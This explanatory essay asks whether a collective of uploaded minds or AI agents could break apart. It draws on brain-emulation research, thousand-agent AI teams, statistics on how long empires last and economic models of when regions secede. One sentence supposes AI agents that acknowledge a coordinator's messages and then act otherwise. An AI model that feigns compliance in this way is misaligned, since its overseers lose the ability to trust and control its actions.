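# Can a collective of uploaded minds or AI systems break apart, and what keeps political units together?

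## What would it mean for a collective of uploads or AI systems to split?

A digital collective is a group of minds that run as software and act on shared decisions. Its members could be uploads, which are human minds run on computers from detailed brain scans, or AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with their own memory and tools. Writers on the long-term future have asked whether such a group could stay one political unit for centuries or longer, or whether it would break up as states and empires have. Nobody can settle this by observation, because uploads do not exist and AI agents have worked in large teams only recently and briefly. Any answer has to draw on the history of human states, some reasoning about what changes when a mind can be copied, and a few experiments on groups of AI agents.

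### Uploads

Uploading, technically called whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Whole Brain Emulation*). Unlike a simulation, which reproduces only a system's outward results, an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. A chatbot that talks convincingly like a dead relative is therefore not an upload of that relative. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had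 none.

Human uploading is a long way off. In September 2026 videos circulated of a virtual fruit fly playing a video game, built on a newly released map of the wiring of a fly's nervous system. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, clarified that "we have not uploaded flies". The map records how many connections run between each pair of neurons. It leaves out the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the neurons, so anyone who builds a model from it has to guess or fit those values. A fly also has only about 140,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, states that the largest piece of human brain yet mapped down to single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. No one has recorded the activity of an entire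 brain neuron by neuron in any animal; the nearest attempt covers about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva. The Allen Institute's article on the same work, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

If uploads arrive, they will be politically unusual because they can be copied. A copy is a second running instance of the same upload or AI model, identical at the start and free to change afterwards. Copies would begin to diverge at once. Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise and chaos alone to make emulations differ, since even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate. Different experiences would add to the divergence, for example if one copy spent a year auditing accounts while another negotiated with a hostile neighbour. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain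 Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, accepts that copies could drift apart but thinks that groups of related uploads could prevent it and become "superorganisms" whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

### AI agents

AI collectives already exist. An AI model is a very large file of numbers fixed by training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of it at once. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one Anthropic model, that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked through a shared database and under several layers of safety controls. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours,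 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

These teams are collectives, but hardly political ones, because people set the task and own the machines, and the agents have no territory or treasury to quarrel over. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that true multiagent systems "are still in their infancy". It reports that agents cooperate efficiently when each can treat the others as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They struggle when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy between them. A lasting collective would consist of such peers, which limits how much we can learn about the next hundred years from a successful 88-hour project.

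### Four kinds of collective

What a split would mean depends a good deal on who the members are. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012) point out in *Superorganism* that a group of uploads might be many copies of one scan or scans of many different people. Copies of one person would start with the same memories, temperament and loyalties, and would know each other's weak points as well as their own. A collective of different people would be much more like an ordinary country, since its members would bring their old religions, families and grudges with them. The history of states probably applies most directly to this kind of collective.

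Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, and these change only if someone trains a copy further. The copies differ in the instructions they have received and what they have stored in memory. In one respect this makes them more alike than copies of a person, because ordinary work does not change a model's weights but would rewire an emulated brain. A mixture of AI models, perhaps from rival companies, lacks this common starting point, and its members may also answer to different owners. Real collectives could combine all of these, but the pure cases are easier to reason about. Evidence about one case, such as an experiment on copies of a language model, is weak evidence about another, such as copies of a person.

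Most writers assume that uploads would remain separate minds that talk to each other. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider what would happen if engineers connected two or more brains so closely that each could consciously access whatever the others had stored. At the extreme, the result would be one mind, just as two brain hemispheres normally support one mind, and cutting the links might leave separate minds again. A fully merged mind has no members who could leave, so the political question of splitting arises only while there are still several parties, each able to decide something for itself.

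### Polities and singletons

A polity is an organised group that can make decisions binding on its members and enforce them. France is a polity, but a reading club is not, since a member who ignores its decisions can stop coming. A polity fragments when it divides into two or more polities that no longer accept a common authority. Secession is fragmentation in which one part leaves and the rest continues. By these definitions, a polity remains whole so long as everybody treats some final decision as binding, even if its parties hate each other, its provinces run their own schools or its agents argue over a plan for months.

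Much of the writing on this subject uses the term "singleton", which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

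Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He adds that, once formed, it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allow it to stop internal challenges from emerging. By definition, a singleton can prevent internal threats, so a world order that broke up involuntarily had already stopped being one or had never been one. It does not follow from this definition that any actual collective would get that ability or keep it.

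In one of Bostrom's examples, all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values, and he would count them together as a singleton even if no government ruled them. Such a world would not be a polity in the sense used here, because nobody in it could enforce anything, and it would stay united only as long as its cultures agreed.

### Survival, unity and constancy of goals

People who call a collective "stable" may mean that it would continue to exist, remain one polity, or keep wanting the same things. These are separate properties, and history has examples of each without the others.

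The Roman state survived without remaining whole or keeping its aims. It lost its western half in the fifth century and carried on in the east until 1453, by which time its emperors hoped mainly to hold on to one city, a much narrower aim than Augustus had. Carthage was still united when Rome destroyed it in 146 BC. A fire could likewise destroy a collective that ran in a single data centre, even if the collective had never split.

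Between 1534 and 1559, England remained one kingdom despite rebellions and repeated changes in its official purposes. The crown broke with the Roman church, returned to it and broke with it again, and executed people for holding opinions it had recently required. The Catholic Church, by contrast, split between 1378 and 1417 even though its purposes stayed the same. Two men, and later three, claimed to be the rightful pope, and the kingdoms of Europe divided over which of them to obey, though all the camps had the same creed and wanted the same things for the Church.

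A saved file could preserve an upload's goals exactly for as long as the storage lasted, even if no running mind pursued them and no living polity remained. Human history has no such case. The literature calls the very long persistence of some feature of the world "lock-in". An argument that a collective's goals will be locked in need not show that the collective will stay united, because the polity could break into fragments that all kept the original goals.

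Unity is not always worth having, and some splits would rescue people from a bad regime. Bostrom notes that when a single state goes bad, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, but that a bad singleton would have no such neighbours.

### How a collective could come apart

The gentlest form of split is an agreed exit. Czechoslovakia became two states on 1 January 1993 after its politicians negotiated the terms, and they divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with population. A digital collective would have computers, stored copies and access keys to divide. Unlike a Czech or Slovak, a member torn between the two sides could copy itself and go with both.

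Secession by force happens when one part leaves and the centre fights to keep it, as Pakistan fought in 1971 to keep the province that became Bangladesh. For software, the outcome would depend on who controls the hardware. A centre that can cut the power to a rebel's machines has little need of an army, while a part that controls its own computers and electricity already has much of what it needs to secede.

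In a civil war over who rules, each side wants control of the whole polity and neither wants to leave, so the polity fragments only if neither can win, as happened for four decades with the rival popes. Copying could make such disputes worse. If a collective's leader were an upload and two copies of that leader each claimed the office, both would remember being appointed to it.

A split is hardest to notice while it is happening if the center loses control slowly. From the ninth century, provincial governors in the Abbasid caliphate, the empire ruled from Baghdad, kept more and more of the taxes and commanded their own troops, while many still had the caliph's name read out at Friday prayers. No one declared independence on a particular day. A useful way to detect this kind of split is to check whether the parts still carry out orders they dislike. A group of AI agents could split in the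 same way if each agent acknowledged the coordinator's messages and then did something else.

### Why a collective might split

The most obvious cause of a split is that members come to want different things. Copies diverge as they have different experiences, different people never agreed in the first place, and AI models from different makers may have had different training. But disagreement doesn't immediately make members leave. Sotala and Valpola, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, observe that people whose goals differ from their group's have an incentive to contribute less than they could and hope that others will do the work. A collective can stay together like this for a long time, even though it is badly run.

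Members can also share every general aim and still have conflicting local interests. Two regions may both want the collective to flourish, but each may want the next power station for itself. Even identical copies can conflict, because some goals refer to whoever holds them. If two copies of one person both want "my survival" and the only computer left can run just one of them, their goals conflict even though they are worded identically.

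Finally, members may lose contact even if they still agree, because a link breaks or messages arrive too slowly to be useful. Loss of contact is not fragmentation in itself, since the parts may accept a common authority again once they can hear from it. But they will have to make decisions in the meantime, and those decisions may conflict. After a year without contact, two halves of a collective that had agreed about everything may find that each has promised the same machines to a different party on behalf of the whole collective.

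## How long have states and empires lasted, and how did they end?

A typical empire has lasted about two centuries, and very few have reached a thousand years. That record gives reason to doubt that a collective of uploads or AI systems would stay together for millennia. But the figures include many endings in which nobody inside the state wanted to leave it. Most of the studies count a state as finished when a neighbour conquers it or one ruling family replaces another, however united its people were.

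### Measuring the life of an empire

Much of the data goes back to the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires in historical atlases and plotted them over time. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) gives areas for about 30 early empires and states, and durations for 20 of them. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997) reports that the median large polity spent 130 years at more than half its greatest size. Polities lasted longer than this in total, because the measure leaves out most of their growth and the last stage of their decline.

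Any such figure depends on when an empire counts as over. Ancient Egypt broke up and reunited more than once, and Taagepera points out that the estimates depend on whether a breakdown was temporary or ended one empire and made room for another. The Byzantine Empire is just as hard to date, because Crusaders took Constantinople and partitioned the empire in 1204, and the Ottomans captured the city for good in 1453. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) suggests that both dates might count as endings.

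How long states have lasted depends most on how China is counted. No Chinese dynasty in the past two millennia has lasted much more than 300 years, according to Washington State University. But if the dynasties count as one state with interruptions, China is among the longest-lived states in history.

### Constant and rising risk

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) used Taagepera's data on 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their mean lifetime was 220 years, according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, and the lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. Lifetimes have this pattern when the risk of ending is the same every year, so an empire in its 200th year would be as likely to end that year as one in its 20th.

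If the risk of ending is constant, the chance of lasting at least t years is e^(−t/T), where T is the mean lifetime. A mean of 220 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.45% and a chance of lasting 1,000 years of e^(−1000/220), or about 1%. An empire that had already survived for five centuries would have the same 1% chance of surviving another thousand years. A polity would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, less than a sixth of the average in Arbesman's sample, to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years.

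Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test on 168 empires from the past five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years and the median 210, and an exponential curve again fitted well. With this longer mean, the chance of reaching 1,000 years rises to about 3.5%. Five of the 168 empires (3%) lasted longer than that, including Venice and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India. The list treats Rome and Byzantium as long continuous empires but splits China into its dynasties, so the exact share of very old empires means little.

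Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience, they applied it to 324 states from MOROS, a dataset of state lifespans, and 291 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies. The pattern was the same in both datasets. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), they left out states after 1800 partly because many still exist and partly because modern states behave differently. Because the risk stopped climbing, a few states could last much longer than usual. Almost no human lives far beyond 100, because our risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years.

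Ageing of this kind would make a very long life less likely even if the average lifetime stayed the same. Suppose a state's yearly risk of ending starts at zero, rises evenly to 0.8% by year 200 and stays there. Its mean lifetime would be about 214 years, close to Arbesman's figure, but its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be less than 0.1%.

It is unclear whether states really become more likely to end as they get older. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand 2024) suggests that young states may look safe because many that died young are missing from the data. A kingdom that collapsed after fifteen years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, and historians may treat a brief regime as a revolt. Most of the data in Seshat was also sampled at hundred-year intervals, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates could easily be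 missing.

To test this idea, Wand assumed that the risk of ending is constant but that longer-lived states are more likely to be recorded. The number of recorded states with lifespan t is then proportional to e^(−at) × (1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the yearly risk of ending and b controls how quickly the chance of being recorded rises with lifespan. The bracket is close to zero for very short lives and close to one for long lives, so the curve rises to a peak and then falls, as the real data do, even though the risk of ending stays constant. This model fitted MOROS almost exactly as well as the rising-risk model, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and fitted Seshat only slightly worse.

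This makes the curve from Scheffer and colleagues weak evidence of ageing, though Wand does not say that it refutes them. Ciliberti's list includes several empires that lasted only a few years, such as Queen Zenobia's in Palmyra, and young empires in the list do not appear safer than older ones. We would expect this if Wand is right, though a list of empires is not a fair sample of all states.

None of these studies found that risk falls with age, which bears on whether a collective could become permanently stable. If some polities had found a much safer way to organise themselves, the fragile ones would have collapsed first and the survivors would have had a lower risk. A few durable polities could go unnoticed in samples of this size, or ageing could have cancelled out their advantage. But there is no sign of a large group of states that became safe after surviving their early troubles.

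### Conquest, collapse and division

We can learn little about cohesion from states like Carthage that were still united when an enemy or an epidemic destroyed them. The most relevant cases are polities whose members divided among themselves, and the large datasets do not help much in finding them.

In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), a state's ending can be the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Kemp flags the changes of dynasty, but says that separating real collapses from changes of elite and recording the causes of each ending still need to be done. So nobody can yet use MOROS to calculate the yearly risk that a state will split.

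Changes in an empire's size give a little indirect evidence of how it ended. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size by counting how many modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Those that lasted longer tended to shrink first, as we would expect if provinces broke away or neighbours took them one at a time. Ciliberti infers that large empires probably fell to rare outside shocks such as invasions or climate crises. The data are not enough to show this, because an empire that suddenly split into three would also have kept its full size until the end.

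Records are better for the last two centuries. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) lists 482 states that existed between 1816 and 2016. It distinguishes states that ended through colonisation, conquest, voluntary unification, dissolution and partition by outside powers. Of these, only dissolution means that a state broke up from within. Nine of the small states on the list ended on 18 August 1866, when they joined a Prussian-led alliance that became the North German Confederation. By most measures these count as nine state deaths, even though the states ended by joining a larger political unit.

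Butcher and Griffiths recorded the type of ending mainly for lesser-known states between 1816 and 1920, so their categories do not give a worldwide total either. Even with better coding, a list of endings would omit most secessions, because the parent state usually survives when a province leaves. Britain lost most of Ireland in 1922 and nearly all its colonies after 1945 without ever ending as a state. The Austro-Hungarian Empire did end when it broke up in 1918, and Butcher and Griffiths class that as a dissolution. Studies of state lifetimes therefore omit much of the fragmentation that has happened and include many conquests that had little to do with it.

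### New states since 1945

For most of history the world moved towards fewer and larger polities. Taagepera estimates that the effective number of polities, a count that gives more weight to those with larger areas, fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years. If the trend continued, there would be a single world polity around the year 4000. Conquest caused much of this consolidation. Fazal notes in *State Death* that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist.

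E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics* counts 131 new states between 1945 and 2016, a threefold increase in the number of states. United Nations membership grew from 51 in 1945 to 193 today, according to the UN's *UN Member States on the Record*. Membership is a less exact measure of new states because some countries that joined later, such as Sweden and Afghanistan, already existed in 1945.

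Most of the 131 new states were former colonies, and roughly a fifth came out of existing states in other ways. Of these, fourteen were Soviet republics other than Russia, about half a dozen came from Yugoslavia, and two came from Czechoslovakia. Bangladesh, Singapore, Eritrea and South Sudan are among the few others. The exact share depends on how one classifies cases such as East Timor, a Portuguese colony that Indonesia occupied before it became independent.

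Decolonisation broke empires apart, but most colonial subjects had never had an equal say in the empire that ruled them, so their departure is weak evidence about whether equal partners stay together. Decolonisation would be a closer precedent for a digital collective in which one group of minds controlled the hardware and the rest obeyed.

Conquest became rare in the same period. *The State of Secession* attributes this to changes in military technology and a growing prohibition on taking territory by force. *Secession and the invisible hand of the international system* (2014) argues that nuclear deterrence and global trade also reduced the value of holding territory, so governments let more regions secede peacefully. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues (2025), in *Nationalism and the Puzzle of Reversing State Size*, put more weight on nationalism. They find that it has both merged and divided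 states, but since the twentieth century the divisions have outweighed the mergers.

Whichever explanation is right, states kept breaking up after their neighbours stopped conquering them. A collective without outside rivals, such as Bostrom's singleton, would not face conquest, one of the main ways states have ended, but it might also lose a reason to stay together. Breakups have since become less frequent. South Sudan was the only new country of the 2010s, as Axios' *Why the world map froze* (2020) reports, and existing governments have an interest in keeping new countries rare. A digital collective might have no outside powers to discourage its members from leaving.

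### Why China reunited and Rome did not

Around AD 100 the Roman and Han Chinese empires each ruled about 60 million people. The Han empire had broken up by 220, and Rome lost its western half in the fifth century. The Sui dynasty reunited China in 589, but the country had been whole for only a few decades in the more than three and a half centuries since the Han. After the Tang dynasty fell in 907, the Song reunited most of the country, and the Mongols, the Ming and the Manchus later ruled all of it. In Europe, the emperor Justinian won back Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, but his successors lost most of these conquests. Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire in 843. The Habsburgs and Napoleon also failed to restore anything like the Roman empire.

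The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), starts with taxation. Rome's Germanic successors gave their soldiers land, and the old tax system declined. Kings who could not pay an army depended on nobles who could refuse to fight. These kings also had to bargain with a church, and later with towns, that had their own power. In northern China, rulers kept or rebuilt the means to count, tax and conscript the population, so a strong regime could raise the money and troops to conquer the others.

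Scheidel also stresses geography. Nomads from the steppe, the grasslands of inner Asia, repeatedly threatened northern China, so its rulers built large armies. Some of the nomads conquered China. Western Europe was much farther from the steppe. Its mountains and seas also separated several rich regions, while China had a large, fertile northern plain from which one ruler could dominate the rest of the country.

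A map by the historian Peter Turchin supports part of this account. It marks the origins of states that controlled at least a million square kilometres before 1800, and many of the marks are in North China while few are in Europe. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that the way states are counted exaggerates the contrast, because each Chinese dynasty gets its own mark while Rome and Byzantium share one.

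The economic historian Philip Hoffman objects to the argument about mountains because China is more mountainous than Europe. But the location of the barriers may matter more than their number. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues simulated competing states on maps of real terrain. In the simulations, China tended to unify and Europe tended to stay divided.

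Rome and China differed in almost everything, including script, religion and how highly they valued political unity, and two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most. China was also divided for centuries at a time, so reunification was less automatic than a list of dynasties suggests.

If Scheidel is right about taxation, a broken polity is easiest to rebuild when at least one fragment keeps a working administration. Unlike a Roman province, each fragment of a digital collective could keep a full copy of the collective's records and software. That would help anyone trying to reunite the collective, but it would also help each fragment manage on its own.

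Scheidel thinks Europe benefited from its failure to reunite. With many rival states, no single ruler could suppress an idea or an invention across the continent. Columbus found backing in Castile after Portugal's king turned him down, and the Elector of Saxony sheltered Luther from the emperor. Rulers who needed money for their wars had to bargain with merchants and parliaments, and Scheidel traces modern economic growth to this competition. But those wars killed millions of people. India was also divided for much of its history, and it didn't produce an industrial revolution. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz gives more credit to Britain's accessible coal and to the land and resources that Europe took in the Americas.

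## When does a part of a state gain by leaving?

A region that leaves a state can have a government closer to its own wishes, but it has to pay for that government by itself. Economists have built a theory of borders on this trade-off. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore set out the standard version in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) and later in a book, *The Size of Nations* (2003). They assume that people choose borders by weighing advantages and disadvantages. This leaves out a lot of history, but it lets them state exactly when a region gains by leaving.

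### The model

Suppose that everyone in the world lives along a line of length 1, at even intervals. A person's place on the line stands both for where they live and for what they want from a government, so neighbours want similar things and people at opposite ends disagree most. A country is a stretch of the line. It has one government, which sits at a point on the line and costs a fixed amount, k, however many people it serves. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, writes a resident's well-being as:

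U = g(1 − al) + y − t

Here g is the benefit of a government that suits the person perfectly, l is the person's distance from the actual government, and a is the share of the benefit lost per unit of distance. Income is y, and t is the tax, which is the same for everyone in a country.

Now divide the line into N equal countries, each with its government in the middle. The farthest residents are 1/(2N) from their government and the average resident is 1/(4N) away, so distance costs the average person ga/(4N). If we count the whole population as 1, the N governments cost each person Nk in tax. More countries mean a smaller loss from distance and a higher tax. The sum of the two is lowest when one more country would save exactly as much in distance as it added in tax, which happens when ga/(4N²) = k. The efficient number of countries is therefore:

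N* = √(ga/4k)

With g = 100, a = 1 and k = 1, the efficient number is √25, or 5.

| Countries | Tax per person | Average loss from distance | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 25.00 | 26.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.17 | 10.17 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.57 | 10.57 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.13 | 11.13 |

### Why voters choose too many countries

If people can create a new country whenever a majority in every affected country agrees, the number of countries settles near √(ga/2k), about 41% more than the efficient number. In the example, this rule gives √50, or about 7 countries.

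A split from one country into two shows why. The single government sits at the midpoint, and the two new ones would sit a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line. Everyone in the two outer quarters, half the population, would be 0.25 closer to a government. People nearer the middle would gain less, and those beside the old capital would be 0.25 farther away. The gains and losses in the middle half cancel out, so the average gain would be only 0.125. But a vote depends on the median gain, which is 0.25. Voters would therefore split the country whenever k is less than ga/4, although the split is worth its cost only when k is less than ga/8.

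Alesina and Spolaore (2000) prove in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* that the same doubling occurs at every step. Going from N countries to N + 1 brings the median person closer by 1/(2N(N + 1)), which is twice the average. In the example, a sixth country would add 1 to everybody's tax. It would save the median voter 1.67 and the average person 0.83, so it would win the vote but leave people worse off on average. An eighth country would save the median voter 0.89, less than the added tax, so the splitting stops at seven.

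A region might also leave without asking anyone. This is much harder to make worthwhile, because the region must pay for a whole government by itself. Suppose a region of length z at the edge of a country of length s considers leaving. The resident with least to gain lives at the new border, s/2 − z from the old government and z/2 from the new one. This person benefits only if ga(s/2 − 3z/2) is greater than k(1/z − 1/s), the rise in tax. With the same numbers as before, no region can satisfy all its residents by leaving until the country covers about 44% of the line, compared with 20% for an efficient country. At that threshold, the first region able to do so would hold a little under a fifth of the country's people, and their tax would rise more than fivefold. Le Breton and Weber (2003), in *The Art of Making Everybody Happy*, likewise note that in the 1997 model no region wants to break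 away once the number of countries is efficient.

So a state can be safe from unilateral secession and still be divided by a vote. A digital collective that wanted to stay whole would have reason to care which of the two its constitution allowed.

### How far to trust the result

The finding that democracy produces too many countries depends heavily on the assumption that people are spread evenly along the line. Radax recalculated the model for many uneven populations, letting people at each border join whichever country they preferred. There were still too many countries only when the population was close to even. In most of the lopsided cases there were too few. In one of these, the best arrangement had three countries, and the most crowded held nearly half the population in less than a fifth of the territory. People just outside that country wanted to join it because its government was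 near and its many taxpayers kept the tax low. Each new arrival lowered the tax further, and eventually only two countries remained.

David Friedman, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, objects that the result also depends on losses rising in a straight line with distance. If they rose faster, a few people at the edge could suffer greatly under the central government but lack the votes to leave it, so majority voting would keep countries too large. He sees no reason to expect a majority to choose the efficient size rather than one that is too large or too small, since it can ignore how much a minority loses. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, finds that the bias towards too many nations tends to persist when countries also choose how much to spend, but this doesn't resolve Friedman's or Radax's objections.

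The fixed cost k is also less certain than it looks. Some costs clearly do not shrink with the population. For example, Le Breton and Weber cite an estimate that maintaining the Icelandic language costs Iceland about 3% of its national product. Governments of small countries do spend a larger share of national income, but Friedman points out that the detailed figures in the book fit the theory badly. Large countries have no statistically significant saving on defence, where we would expect them to save most. They do save significantly on schooling, where we would expect less saving because even a small country has many schools.

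There is better evidence on the cost of difference. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore 2022) reviews studies finding that ethnic groups culturally farther from the central government are more likely to fight it. In Yugoslavia, measures of how closely the ethnic groups were related helped predict when each part broke away. Economists have also tested the trade-off on the borders Soviet planners drew in Central Asia. But borders change so rarely, and for so many reasons at once, that we can't get values for a or k from this evidence.

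### War, trade and empire

The threat of war makes large countries more attractive, because their people meet fewer foreigners and more taxpayers share the cost of an army. Alesina and Spolaore added this threat to the model by having pairs of people meet at random and produce something to share. If the two come from different countries, then with probability p they end up in a conflict, and the one whose country spends more on defence gets the larger share. If each person's stake is e, voters now choose √((ga − pe)/2k) countries. If pe is 50 in the earlier example, the number falls from seven to five.

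The model therefore predicts that states will break up when the world becomes safer, as several did after the Cold War. It also predicts that part of the saving on defence will disappear, because the new small states each need their own army. If the world starts with only a few large countries, there may even be more conflicts than before, because there are more borders. For a collective with no outside rivals, p is zero, and the example again gives seven polities.

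Free trade has a similar effect. If goods cannot cross borders, a small country has a small market and will probably be poor. With open trade, its market is the world. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg note in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (2004) that Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, was the richest country per head in 2000. They had tested the idea in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (2000) and found that the economic benefit of size depends on how open a country is to trade. Leaving can still reduce trade, though. *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, published by E-International Relations, notes that Canada trades far less with the United States than its provinces trade with one another, despite a free trade agreement.

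This account fits the period since 1945 but not the nineteenth century. Between 1820 and the First World War, international trade rose from about 2% of world output to 8%, while the number of states fell from 125 to 54. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) explains both periods by separating two jobs of government, providing services such as schools and regulating markets. Regions disagree about services but mostly agree about market regulation. A single government can do both jobs, or small countries can provide the services while an international union, such as the European Union, regulates the market, though two levels of government cost more than one.

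When transport first becomes cheaper, the extra trade does not justify a second level of government, so the efficient response is to remove borders by merging countries. As trade keeps growing, countries become so large that their services suit few of their residents. It then becomes more efficient to set up a union and let the countries inside it shrink. In the middle of this process, powerful regions can instead conquer their trading partners and impose their own preferences on them. Empires end in the model when a union becomes a more efficient way to reach the same markets. In data since 1870, Gancia and colleagues find that rising trade went with territorial expansion before international unions existed and with contraction afterwards. These are correlations, and the same decades saw two world wars and the spread of nationalism.

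### Paying a region to stay

If a split would leave people worse off on average, those who want unity could in principle pay the others to stay. The original model rules this out by making taxes equal, which Alesina and Spolaore justify by arguing that voters would reject compensation. Once the borders are fixed, half the voters live farther than average from the government and want compensation, while the other half would have to pay for it, so even a tiny cost of running the scheme is enough to defeat it.

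Le Breton and Weber assume that a country, or a region that breaks away from it, can set any taxes it likes. They ask which taxes would leave no region able to do better alone. If the population is evenly spaced, the country should compensate people for exactly half of what they lose by being far from the capital. For example, if someone at the border loses 10 more from distance than someone beside the capital, the person at the border should pay 5 less in tax. Border regions may leave if they get no compensation, while full compensation would make the central regions prefer leaving to paying for it. When people cluster in opposed camps, a country may be worth keeping together but impossible to hold together without such payments.

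Governments rarely compensate people who dislike their policies. Spolaore suggests that such payments are often unfair or hard to carry out, because the dissatisfied region may be richer than the regions that would have to pay it. Promises are also hard to believe if the centre can cancel them once the threat of secession has passed. Friedman offers Quebec as a possible exception, because it has won privileges from the Canadian government, apparently in return for staying.

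*A Dynamic Theory of Secession*, by Joan Esteban and three other economists, treats staying together as a bargain that the groups in a country must renew in every period. The group in power offers the other group a share of what they produce together. A small enough group will always get an offer it can accept. Conflict can arise when a group's size does not match its contribution. A small group that produces a lot can gain by leaving. An article on the research from Bocconi University gives the example of Aceh, a resource-rich province of Indonesia where a rebellion began in 1976. When a group is large and poor, the rulers may want to push it out. Two large groups of similar wealth are the most likely to part peacefully if they want different policies, as the Czechs and Slovaks did.

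In this theory, unlike in the original model, patient groups are more likely to secede, because secession brings immediate losses but permanently ends the need to bargain with the other group. Minds that expected to run for thousands of years might give more weight to the distant future than human voters do. If so, they would be more willing to accept those losses.

### Software minds

Alesina and Spolaore wrote about human countries, so applying their formulas to uploads or AI agents is an inference without direct evidence. In both formulas, the number of polities depends on a single ratio, ga/k, which is the loss from disagreement divided by the cost of a government.

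This ratio is 100 in the example above, but it would be lower in a collective of near-identical members. If the members were copies that had diverged only a little, and disagreement did a hundredth as much harm, the ratio would be 1. A single polity would then be the best arrangement, and no majority would vote to divide it. In general, a single polity survives a vote as long as ga is less than 4k.

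The ratio would rise again if institutions were easy to copy. A new human state has to draft laws, train judges and set up a tax office, but a digital one could copy most of this as files. If k also fell to a hundredth of its value, the ratio would return to 100. The members would again vote for seven polities, even though they hardly disagreed about anything, because a separate government would cost almost nothing.

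A collective that grew by copying its members could become easier to divide without any member changing its mind. In the model, k is the cost of a government divided by the whole population. If the population grew to 100 times its size while the range of opinion and the cost of each government stayed the same, k would fall to a hundredth of its value and the number of polities would rise tenfold.

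Some costs would not fall this way, because each new polity would need its own hardware, electricity and protection, which cannot be copied like a file. It would also lose a form of insurance. When Catalonia has a worse recession than the rest of Spain, it receives money from the other regions. Similarly, a data centre that lost power could borrow capacity from the rest of its collective. But separate polities could agree to share capacity, much as they could trade. In the model of Gancia and colleagues, the ease of moving data would favour many small polities under one set of market rules. Such a union would be a polity only if it could enforce those rules.

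Similar members may also fight about other things. Spolaore distinguishes policies, which everyone in a polity has to share, from goods that only one party can have. People with similar tastes agree more easily about policies but compete for the same goods. Morelli, Esteban and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Theory of Secessionist vs Centrist Conflict*, find that cultural similarity between groups makes fights over secession less likely relative to fights over control of the central government. If this carries over to copies, we should expect more struggles for command than attempts to leave.

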